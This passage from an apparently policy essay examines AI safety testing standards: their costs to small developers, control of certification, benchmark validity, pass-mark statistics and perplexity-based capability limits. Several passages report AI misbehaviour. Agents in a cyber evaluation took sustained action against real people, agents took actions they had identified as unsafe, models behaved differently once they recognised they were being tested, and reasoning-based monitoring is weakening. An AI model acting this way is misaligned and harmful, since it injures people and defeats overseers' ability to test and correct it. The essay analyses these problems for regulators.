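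Suppose an AI standard requires a test campaign that costs $2 million. That is 2% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $100 million, but 0.01% for one that earns $20 billion. If both keep 10% of their revenue as profit before testing, one campaign takes a fifth of the smaller developer's annual profit and five take all of it. Five campaigns would take 0.5% of the larger developer's profit.

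| | Smaller developer | Larger developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $100 million | $20 billion |
| Profit before testing | $10 million | $2 billion |
| Profit after one campaign | $8 million | $1.998 billion |
| Profit after five campaigns | Nothing | $1.99 billion |

The comparison assumes that both developers need the same number of campaigns. A large developer might have to test ten models, and a small one only one. A weak model may also need less testing, because it can't do much harm even without safeguards. The burden will be heaviest for a small developer whose model is nearly as capable as the leaders', and customers have the most to gain from that kind of competitor.

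The published costs of automated testing are far below $2 million. TechCrunch reported in April 2025 that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, had spent about $2,767 running OpenAI's o1 model through seven benchmarks. Later that year, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reported a cost of about $40,000 for 21,730 test runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, or less than $2 a run. These figures cover computing but not the work of designing the tests. Even so, costs of this size would not keep out a serious developer.

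Human experts could make a testing campaign much more expensive. If 20 specialists worked full time for six weeks at $200 an hour, their time would cost $960,000. Two such teams, one for biology and one for cyberattacks, would cost nearly $2 million, not counting laboratories or computing. Whether testing costs exclude small developers therefore depends largely on how much human work the standard requires.

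Testing in stages could reduce the burden. Every model would get a cheap automated test, and human experts would test only those that showed worrying capabilities. Developers could also share the cost of designing the tests, with contributions based on revenue. Beyond that, each would pay only to run the tests on its own model. The largest companies might then expect more influence over the tests because they had paid for most of the design.

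A government could pay for the testing or do it itself. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) lists the burden of proving compliance as one of the ways performance rules differ. Taxpayers bear most of the cost if a public institute has to show that a model fails, but if the developer has to show that it passes, a small firm may run out of money before it gets a result.

Free testing doesn't help if developers have to wait too long for it. Senator James Abourezk, who led hearings on product testing in the 1970s, argued that a shortage of laboratories could itself keep products off the market. An AI developer that waited six months for a free test might lose more in sales than it saved in fees. A public institute could reserve places for small developers, but it would still need enough experts and computers to keep the queue short.

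Governments could also exempt small developers, but a small company can release a dangerous model. Montgomery and colleagues more cautiously advise agencies to weigh the cost of measurement and consider whether a rule would disproportionately harm small businesses. Their advice supports cheaper tests or subsidies more clearly than it supports exempting risky models from testing.

### Who controls the test

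Established firms may have an advantage even if testing is free. Firms that help write a test know their own products best, and may focus the test on hazards they have already learned to control. A newcomer may control the same hazards in a way the test doesn't measure. During the table-saw proceeding, Bosch and the manufacturers' trade group argued that a square probe might delay detection and produce a deeper cut than a finger-shaped one. CPSC found no evidence for this but said testers could use a cylindrical probe instead.

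A new product may also not fit any existing test. FTC staff criticised the American Gas Association for refusing to certify products that no national standard covered. Under such a policy, competitors on the standards committee can delay a new product by working slowly on the standard. Underwriters Laboratories and Factory Mutual, another large certifier, said they were willing to test products without a written standard. An AI tester could also judge a new type of model against the general aim of a standard, although this would give the tester more discretion and the developer less certainty.

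Early access to a test can be as valuable as a role in writing it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a popular website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models. The researchers found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and that developers could choose which scores to publish. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%.

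The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis, and several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competing developer. Chatbot Arena measures which answers people prefer, so the findings are not direct evidence about safety tests. But extra attempts would help on a safety test too, because a developer that can try 27 versions and submit the best has a better chance of passing than one that can try only once, even if their models are equally safe on average.

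A tester could give every developer the same number of attempts and use new questions each time. It would then have to keep the questions secret, which would make it harder for a developer to find out that a bad question had caused it to fail. An independent reviewer could examine disputed questions without showing them to the developers. If the leading companies ran the tester, they would also need to keep their own engineers from seeing the questions.

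Certifiers can gain power over a market when officials accept results from only a few of them. In the 1970s, American regulations often required approval from a "nationally recognized" laboratory without giving clear criteria for recognition. FTC staff said federal workplace rules that named Underwriters Laboratories and Factory Mutual had in practice excluded nearly every other laboratory from this testing. A 1979 study also found some certification markets closed to competition, but it relied on interviews instead of market-share data and was done for an association of independent laboratories whose members wanted the work.

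Underwriters Laboratories replied that it had earned its position through good service. It testified that 17 of the 18 states that had formally interpreted the term "approved equipment" accepted electrical certifications from other laboratories. AI regulators could avoid a similar dispute by publishing their criteria for testers before any developer has to find a tester.

Open accreditation lets any laboratory that meets the criteria offer the test. It can help capable but little-known testers compete, and one evaluation of a laboratory can satisfy several agencies. However, developers might look for the most lenient tester, and testers might relax their requirements to win business. A regulator could reduce this risk by assigning testers at random and occasionally repeating their work. Dividing the work among many small testers could also raise costs if each needed its own experts and secure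 computers.

The FTC's 1978 proposal included special duties for certifiers that were effectively the only choice in a market where government bodies relied on them. These certifiers could not discriminate because of a manufacturer's size, country or trade association membership, or demand tests that went beyond what reasonable buyers would expect. In one of the FTC's examples, a certifier of tyre durability could not test whether a tyre would survive deliberate slashing unless it disclosed that its approval covered this.

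The same certifiers would have had to accept another laboratory's results unless substantial evidence showed that the results were unreliable. They could have considered the laboratory's independence, staff, equipment and record, and charged the manufacturer a reasonable fee for checking. An AI developer could benefit from a similar rule if several customers or governments demanded the same test. Without such a rule, it might pay for the $2 million campaign several times without learning anything new about its model.

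The proposal also banned retesting a changed product unless the new test would describe its safety or performance more accurately. This rule would be harder to apply to AI, because a little extra training can weaken a model's safeguards. But a full campaign after every monthly update would cost the smaller developer $24 million a year, or 24% of its revenue. It would be cheaper to run an automated test after each update, and a full campaign only if the results changed noticeably or the developer had made a major change. An established developer with its own testing staff might prefer the monthly campaigns.

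## Can the safety of an AI model be measured well enough to set a pass mark?

AI safety tests are good enough to support a pass mark for a few harms, but they are weakest for the harms people fear most. A test can fail to measure safety even if it is cheap, independent and open to every developer. Coglianese warns that performance-based rules can work poorly, and even create new problems, when regulators cannot adequately define, measure or monitor performance.

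### What a pass mark needs

To set a defensible pass mark, a standards body needs a clearly defined outcome and a test that gives similar results when another laboratory repeats it. It also needs evidence that the results predict harm in real use, and a reason to choose one threshold over a slightly higher or lower one. The limit CPSC proposed for table saws came close to meeting all four conditions, because injury data linked the depth of a measured cut to real harm.

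A general-purpose AI model is harder to test than a single-purpose one because it has so many uses. In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) compare such a model to a Swiss army knife. A regulator can describe what a good tumour classifier should do, but nobody can list in advance everything people will do with a model that also writes software and gives legal advice. Coglianese and Crum conclude that performance standards are unlikely to be strong candidates for regulating these models, because monitoring and enforcement are too difficult, and they prefer management-based rules.

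Their argument is persuasive against a single score that certifies a model as safe. It is weaker against a standard for one harm, such as help with cyberattacks, because a tester can define that harm without listing the model's other uses. Measurement is also much better for some harms than for others:

| Harm | Can testers define it and repeat the test? | Do results predict real harm? | Is there a basis for a threshold? |
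|---|---|---|---|
| Answering known kinds of harmful request | Fairly well | Partly | Little |
| Breaking into computer networks | Fairly well, in a test network | Partly | Some, by comparison with human attackers |
| Helping novices make biological weapons | Only with costly human trials | Uncertain | Some, by comparison with a search engine |
| Misbehaving in an unfamiliar setting | Poorly | Poorly | Very little |
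| Rare catastrophic failure | Not directly | Poorly | Only a judgment about acceptable risk |

Refusal is relatively easy to test. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared two tests of refusal. AgentHarm scores how much of a harmful task a model completes with software tools, and the other uses forbidden requests worded to get around refusals. After adjustment for general knowledge, the two tests' rankings of 19 models had a correlation of 0.72, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

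That is encouraging, although the estimate is imprecise. When the researchers resampled the companies that made the models, the plausible range was 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests also include only requests that the testers thought of, so a model that refuses them all might still answer a dangerous question of another kind.

Some cyber tasks are easier to score, because an agent either gets into the test network or doesn't. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that the recent open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Tests that can detect such a change are precise enough to compare models, but the damage a model could do also depends on how well its targets defend themselves.

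Making these tests more realistic can make them dangerous. According to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations took sustained action against real people. The institute had given the agents internet access because an attacker would have it. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened its controls, and resumed most of its testing by October 2026.

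Most testers avoid this danger by running agents in closed test environments. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that 34 of 40 benchmarks do this. In several of the 40, agents recognised an action as unsafe and took it anyway, so testing whether an agent can identify dangerous actions is a poor substitute for observing what it does.

Testers can't ethically let volunteers try to make a pathogen, so they have to use a proxy to measure how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon. For example, they might compare how well novices complete a harmless laboratory task with and without the model's help. The result would be useful, but someone would still have to judge how much the harmless task resembles the dangerous one.

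### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. An intelligence test has low construct validity if people pass it by memorising the answers. An AI safety benchmark has the same problem if a model can do well on it without being safe.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest review of the question. It covers 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models, selected from 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. Twenty-nine experts recorded how each paper defined the property to be measured, chose its questions, scored the answers and justified its claims.

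About 78% of the papers defined the property, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. The reviewers give "harmlessness" as an example. Two testers might disagree about whether explaining how a historical nerve gas attack worked is harmful, so the same model could pass one tester's test and fail the other's.

Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53.4% presented evidence that their benchmark was valid. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. For a standards body, the missing uncertainty estimates are the most immediate problem. If one model scores 91% and another 89%, a pass mark of 90% passes the first and fails the second, even when the difference is due to chance.

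The review has limits. A second expert checked 46 of the papers and agreed only moderately with the first. The sample ends in 2024 and leaves out tests that companies published without peer review. Only about 8% of the benchmarks concerned alignment, the area closest to safety, although a vague definition is probably a bigger problem there than in arithmetic.

Even a well-defined safety benchmark may mostly measure how capable a model is. To test for this, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability score.

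| Benchmark | What it covers | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common false beliefs | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful choices in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

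For comparison, the mathematics scores on the SAT and ACT, the two main American college entrance exams, have a correlation of about 82%, so ETHICS was about as closely related to general capability as these two mathematics tests are to each other. A developer could pass a standard that used ETHICS by training a larger model, without doing any work on safety. A small model might fail even if it was too weak to do much harm.

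A benchmark whose scores correlate highly with capability may still be useful, because more capable models may really cause fewer accidents. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark measures safety. On the benchmarks with negative correlations, more capable models tended to behave worse, so a standards body can't assume that safety improves as models become more capable.

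The models in the 2024 study are now old, but newer work has found further problems. Wang and colleagues ran three agent-safety benchmarks on the same 18 models, released in 2024 and 2025, and got three different rankings. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the best safety score on AgentHarm. On R-Judge, which tests whether models can identify unsafe behaviour in records of an agent's actions, the same model correctly classified only 4% of the harmless records.

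AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, which may have helped the small model. Wang and colleagues argue that one benchmark's score can't replace another's, because each benchmark measures a different behaviour. They don't treat the disagreement as a fault in any one benchmark. A customer who asks only for "a good agent-safety score" hasn't specified what the agent must do safely.

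Even the formula for a score can defeat its purpose. R-Judge's main score, called F1, gives no direct credit for recognising harmless records. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that answers "unsafe" every time gets

2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

Five of the 21 models with valid results scored between 0.30 and 0.57, though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. A pass mark of 0.6 would have failed these five models and passed the program that always gave the same answer. A score that weighted both kinds of record equally would have given the program 0.5, the same as guessing.

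Standards bodies should also be wary of patterns found in only a few models. Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between scores on AgentHarm and R-Judge when they compared seven models, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A committee that had tested only the first seven might have written a rule to balance two goals that weren't in conflict.

The answer key can be wrong too. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert knowledge, found 16 official answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. A model that answered all 99 questions correctly could have scored as low as 84%. Physics questions usually have one right answer, whereas graders of a safety test often have to judge whether a paragraph of advice is dangerous.

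### How reliable is a model that passes once?

A model may pass a test and then fail the same test an hour later, because most models choose their words partly at random. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured this inconsistency in 18 models. They wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into families of four closely related versions, building each family from a question that at least one of five models had answered wrongly.

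The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When the researchers required correct answers across repeated attempts and related versions of a question, these models' scores fell to between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. All five had answered every family of related questions correctly at least once, so they had the ability but didn't use it consistently.

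These aren't safety questions, and the researchers chose them because models had trouble with them. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. A regulator therefore can't use the result to estimate how often a model will give dangerous advice. But the result shows how much a standard depends on whether it requires one success or many. A model that refuses a harmful request 97% of the time looks safe on one try, but someone who sent the request 20 times would have about a 46% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, assuming the attempts were independent.

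### How many tests would prove that a failure is rare?

Testers can calculate how much evidence a clean test provides. Suppose a model fails each independent trial with probability p. The chance that it completes n trials without failing is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model's failure rate is 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 trials is about 5%. A tester who sees none can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is no more than about 0.1%. In general, when there are no failures, this upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials. The actual rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that.

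| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | About 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | About 4.7 million |

A failure limit of one in a thousand is too high when a failure could lead to catastrophe. If people sent a model 10 million hostile requests in a year, that limit would allow 10,000 harmful answers. A limit of one in a million would allow 10, and even one might be too many if it helped someone make a weapon.

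Automated tests could reach the larger number. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard reported costs of $2 or less per run, so three million runs would cost up to $6 million. But if experts paid $200 an hour spent one minute checking each answer, that would take 50,000 hours and add $10 million.

Spending more on testing doesn't ensure that the trials are independent. The calculation assumes that each trial is a separate random draw from the requests the model will receive in use. If a tester writes 3,000 requests by rewording 30 basic ideas, the test may contain little more information than 30 trials. With 30 trials and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 10%, compared with 0.1% for 3,000 independent trials.

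The assumption holds even less for determined attackers, who look for a weakness rather than choosing requests at random. They learn from each refusal and, when something works, use it again and tell other people. Every copy of the model has the same weakness. A model could fail one request in a million on average and still fail almost every time for someone who had found the right request. For deliberate misuse, a better measure is how much time and skill a capable attacker needs to get a harmful answer, although the result depends on who the testers hire.

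Developers might try to reduce the number of trials by using several safeguards and testing each separately. Suppose refusal training misses one harmful request in a thousand and an output filter also misses one in a thousand. If the two failed independently, only one harmful request in a million would get past both, and the developer could test each with thousands of trials instead of millions. But a request that gets past one may well get past the other. If half of the harmful requests that get past the refusal training also get past the filter, one in 2,000 gets past both.

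Counting failures also ignores how bad they are. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and finds that 79% reduce safety to the share of tests passed or failed. Suppose one model gives a rude answer ten times in a thousand and another gives usable weapon instructions once in a thousand. The second model has the better pass rate. The review recommends multiplying the severity of each harm by its likelihood, as safety engineers do.

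The recommendation would improve most benchmarks, but it is harder to apply to catastrophes because nobody has good estimates of either number. Engineers who estimate the risk of a nuclear accident can at least use records of how often pumps and valves fail. AI developers have few comparable records, and those from last year's model may not apply to this year's.

### Two older tests that misled regulators

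The foam insulation case that the FTC provisionally settled in 1974 shows how a repeatable test can measure a product under the wrong conditions. In one of the ASTM tests then in use, a laboratory held a flame to a small strip of foam lying flat, and sellers could describe the foam as "self-extinguishing" if it stopped burning. Inside a room, though, burning walls and ceilings heat one another and hot gases collect overhead, so the same foam could burn fast and spread the fire.

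Laboratories could repeat the test and get the same result, but the way a strip of foam burned did not reliably predict how foam would burn in a room. Under the settlement, manufacturers agreed to fund a $5 million research programme on fire hazards. After the small test proved unreliable, American building codes adopted something close to a design standard with an equivalence clause. They now generally require builders to cover foam insulation with a barrier such as half-inch plasterboard, but allow exceptions for products that pass larger fire tests.

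AI testers make a similar assumption when they use short conversations to predict what an agent will do over several days with access to email and a bank account. A larger test could help, as it did for foam. But AI testers can't build an equivalent of the fire laboratory's typical room, because a general-purpose model has no typical setting.

A test can also fail when the limit is clear and the measurement is accurate, as happened with the US limit on nitrogen oxides from diesel cars. Volkswagen installed software that recognised when a car was being officially tested and turned the emissions controls fully on. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted using the software, which it had installed in about 11 million cars worldwide.

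Unlike a foam sample in a laboratory, an AI model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested, even if nobody at the company intended it to. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit records for its Claude Mythos 5.2 model, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, a regulator wouldn't know whether to adjust the model's score up or down.

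Chinese models have this problem too. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone within a few months from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching US models.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, where agents ran into warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six behaved worse in the tests, unlike Volkswagen's cars, which behaved better when they recognised a test. The gap between tests and real use seemed to depend on what a model thought the test was for, since merely knowing about the test had no significant effect.

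The study shows that a regulator can't correct for the problem just by raising the pass mark, because the score could be too high or too low depending on the model and the test. Either error can put the wrong models on the market. The study covers one company's tests, so it doesn't show that safety tests are generally too harsh.

Investigators caught Volkswagen by measuring its cars' exhaust emissions on the road. The nearest equivalent for AI is to monitor agents after release, often by having one AI model review the actions and written reasoning of another. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from the AI Security Institute's testing that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning is less useful if the model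 can do more without writing its reasoning down.

Rawie noted that a laboratory can certify an ordinary product without testing the unit a customer buys. Copies of an AI model are identical, so this is less of a problem for the model itself. But customers add their own instructions, software tools and data, and the combination may behave in ways the laboratory never saw.

### Are imperfect tests still worth using?

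Safety tests are much better at identifying dangerous models than at confirming that a model is safe. Supporters of testing can reply that no test is perfect and that a rough measurement is better than a developer's promise. This is a good argument for running the tests, but a less convincing one for treating a pass as proof of safety.

A model that fails 1% of the time will fail about 30 times in 3,000 independent trials, and the chance that it never fails is less than one in a trillion. A test of that size will almost certainly catch such a model, but it can't prove that a model with no failures is safe enough for a catastrophic risk. A standard could therefore use the test to keep clearly unsafe models off the market without allowing developers to advertise a pass as a guarantee of safety.

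Many of the faults in current benchmarks are also fixable. Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, including a precise definition of the property being measured, separate scores for its different parts, and uncertainty estimates for every main result. They also advise testers to keep some questions secret, because published questions may have been in a model's training data. They judge GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, to be generally valid for measuring how well a model solves such problems, but are more cautious about using it to measure logical reasoning in general. A safety standard could be limited in the same way, certifying that a model refuses a stated set of requests rather than that it is safe.

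Better statistics may help to separate safety from capability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) combines two existing methods. Social scientists look for a few hidden abilities that could explain many test scores, but when they apply this method to language models, the main "ability" often turns out to be the size of the model. Computer scientists predict scores from size, but tend to ignore errors in the scores. In Kearns's statistical model, size affects abilities, and abilities affect scores with some error.

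This combined model explained a large set of public benchmark results more simply than the social scientists' method, and predicted scores on benchmarks it hadn't been fitted to more accurately than the computer scientists' method. Kearns studied reasoning tasks, so the approach still has to be shown to work for safety. If it did, a standards body could check whether a developer's score had improved because of its safeguards or only because its model was larger.

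Improving how well tests predict behaviour in real use may matter more. Hsu and Arnesen say OpenAI has started to track the gap between its models' behaviour in safety tests and in real use. A standard could require developers to report this gap and repeat the test when the gap becomes too large. Smaller developers would have fewer real conversations to compare, so their estimates would be less precise.

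In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute says that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk. It wants to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards, rather than impose requirements. Developing best practice before setting formal standards makes sense for harms that testers still measure poorly, because a pass mark is difficult to change once contracts and laws depend on it.

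Real use can also supply the trials that laboratories don't have the resources to run. A model that handles 10 million conversations a day gets through three million in a little over seven hours, and the requests come from real users rather than testers. The developer learns from these conversations only if it can recognise the failures, and by the time the first catastrophic failure occurs, it may be too late to prevent the harm.

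## What happens to competition when the safety test is unreliable?

A test that sometimes gives the wrong result hurts some developers more than others. Suppose a standard allows a model to give harmful answers to at most 1% of hostile prompts. The tester sends 1,000 of these prompts and passes any model that gives ten or fewer harmful answers. A model with a true rate of 0.8% meets the standard but would fail the test about 18% of the time, while a model with a true rate of 1.2% violates the standard but would pass about 35% of the time.

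These errors come from chance. If p is the model's true rate and n is the number of prompts, the measured rate typically misses p by about

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With 1,000 prompts and a rate near 1%, the typical error is 0.3 percentage points. Both models are only 0.2 points from the limit, so the test can't reliably tell them apart. With 10,000 prompts, the typical error falls to 0.1 points. Halving the error takes four times as many prompts.

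| | 1,000 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Model at 0.8% wrongly fails | 18% | 1% |
| Model at 1.2% wrongly passes | 35% | 3% |
| Model at 0.8% passes if its developer must prove compliance with 95% confidence | 10% | 66% |

A regulator worried about catastrophes might well require proof, with 95% confidence, that a model is under the limit, so that models over it would almost never pass. But a model could then give at most four harmful answers in 1,000 prompts, or 83 in 10,000. A developer whose model was only slightly under the limit would have little chance of passing unless it paid for the larger test.

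The larger test, with 10,000 prompts instead of 1,000, is cheap if software does all the work. At $2 a prompt, it costs $20,000 instead of $2,000. If an expert paid $200 an hour spends half an hour on each prompt, it costs $1 million instead of $100,000. A large developer can spread that fixed cost over far more sales than a small one can.

A developer that can't afford the larger test can make its model more cautious instead. To have a 95% chance of passing under the simple rule, the model needs a true rate of about 0.62% on the 1,000-prompt test, compared with 0.85% on the 10,000-prompt test. The extra caution prevents some harm, but if the model also refuses more legitimate requests, customers may prefer a competitor's.

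Repeated attempts can even give the less safe model a better chance of passing. If its developer can take the 1,000-prompt test five times and submit the best result, the model with a 1.2% failure rate passes about 88% of the time. The model with a 0.8% failure rate passes 82% of the time if its developer can afford only one attempt. A tester can prevent this by combining the results of all attempts. Five attempts then count as one test of 5,000 prompts, and the less safe model's chance of passing falls to about 11%.

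### Who decides what is adequate?

Testing with more prompts helps only if the standard sets a numerical limit. If it requires a model to be "adequately safe", someone has to decide how many harmful answers are too many and how serious each one is. Two judges could reasonably disagree about whether a 0.9% rate of harmful answers is acceptable.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman (30 November 2026), proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. In a short commentary with the same title, Downes (2026) quotes the condition for passing each limit, which is to show that "sufficient safeguards are in place", and calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too dismissive, since a strict judge could use the same words to stop nearly any model. Until someone names the judge, a developer can't know how strict that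 judge will be.

A judge who works for a competitor gains if the developer being tested fails. In *Hydrolevel*, competitors misused even a fairly clear rule about fuel cutoffs. A vague rule would make such a scheme harder to prove, because the judge wouldn't have to misread anything. An outside auditor may not be much more independent. If three large developers provide most of its income, it has a reason to accept their usual methods and question a newcomer's. An excluded developer would also struggle to show that its model was equivalent to approved ones, because a vague standard wouldn't specify in what respect they had to be equivalent.

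Vague wording lets a fair judge accept a good method that the drafters never imagined. A developer might present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. But this approach requires a lot of trust in the person who reads the safety case.

### New Zealand's leaking houses

In the early 1990s, New Zealand replaced its prescriptive building rules with a national code that stated the results buildings had to achieve. Some of the wording was vague. The clause on outside moisture required buildings to provide "adequate resistance" to water getting in and accumulating. Builders could follow a method the government had already accepted, or persuade the local council or an approved private certifier that another method would work. Private certifiers competed with councils for this work, so a strict certifier risked losing customers.

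Many builders then adopted a Mediterranean style, with smooth plaster-like walls and little or no roof overhang. They often fixed the cladding directly to the frame, leaving no gap for water to drain. In 1995 a revised timber standard allowed kiln-dried pine framing without preservative. Water entered through cracks and joints, couldn't get out, and rotted the frames. An inspector could not have seen the rot when a house was finished, because it takes time to develop.

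In 2002 an official inquiry led by Don Hunn described a systemic failure. In 2009 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government that the problem affected 22,000 to 89,000 homes, with a consensus figure of 42,000, and put the cost at NZ$11.3 billion.

The form of the code was only part of the problem. The timber standard specified a material, and builders who followed it exactly could still end up with a rotten frame. Vancouver had a similar wave of leaking apartment buildings under more prescriptive rules. Peter May (2003), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, blames weak accountability for much of New Zealand's failure. The code gave builders freedom, but the people meant to check the results didn't check them well enough.

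The Building Act 2004 ended the private certifiers' role, required councils to become accredited for building control, and introduced licences for builders and designers. The code still specified results, but the government's accepted methods became much more detailed. They included treated framing and a risk score for each house based on features such as wind exposure, roof overhangs and decks. Riskier walls needed a drained gap behind the cladding.

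Builders could still propose other methods. But councils had paid much of the compensation for leaking houses, partly because many of the builders responsible had gone out of business. A council that approved an unfamiliar wall gained almost nothing if the wall worked and could face a large claim if it leaked. So in practice, the accepted methods worked much like a design standard.

This caution can protect established suppliers. New Zealand's Commerce Commission studied the market for home-building supplies and reported in 2022 that the regulatory system encouraged designers, builders and councils to favour familiar products over new or competing ones. One company supplied about 94% of the country's plasterboard. The commission also criticised suppliers' rebates to merchants, so the leaking houses can't fully explain that dominance.

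AI rule-writers would face similar pressure after a model passed its test and then caused serious harm. If they couldn't quickly write a better test, they would probably ask what careful developers do and require everyone to do it. The largest companies would have the most engineers available to answer, and would recommend the filters and training methods they already used. An unreliable performance standard can therefore end up excluding the same firms that a design standard would.

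### A number that favours one training method

A number gives a judge less discretion than the word "adequate", but it can also favour some developers. OpenAI suggested measuring its limits by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards.

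A language model predicts text one small piece at a time. Suppose it gives the pieces that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, up to p_N. Its log-perplexity, which researchers also call loss, is

−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that always gave the correct piece a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4. Better predictions mean lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

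Pachocki proposes common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross them until people could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One advantage of perplexity is that it can reveal progress early. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculated from OpenAI's figures for 13 models that log-perplexity had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

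However, the measurement covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results such as solving a problem or writing working code. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

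Kaplan's main evidence compares OpenAI's losses with an overall capability score that Anthropic calculates from its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

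If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, they would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. The limit doesn't specify a training method, but it would have stopped a company that relied on better pretraining and not one that relied on reinforcement learning. The sulphur rule that forced power companies to buy scrubbers had a similar fault, because it measured one step in the process instead of what came out of the chimney.

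A limit on loss would also give every developer a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could make models less safe. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. If that is right, the limit could shift sales towards models that rely more on the riskier method.

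Kaplan works for one of OpenAI's main competitors and so has a stake in the argument. But the table uses OpenAI's own losses, and Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining. The proposal isn't obviously designed to help OpenAI either, because OpenAI's loss is now falling quickly and a strict limit would restrict its next models. Publishing the figures also showed competitors how much progress OpenAI had made.

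The choice of test text also matters. OpenAI measured its models on material from its own codebase. If a limit were measured on computer code, a developer specialising in software would probably reach it sooner than one specialising in medicine or law. Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different data and in different units, so Kaplan warns that only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset, which would make the scores comparable, but somebody would still have to choose how much of the dataset was code.

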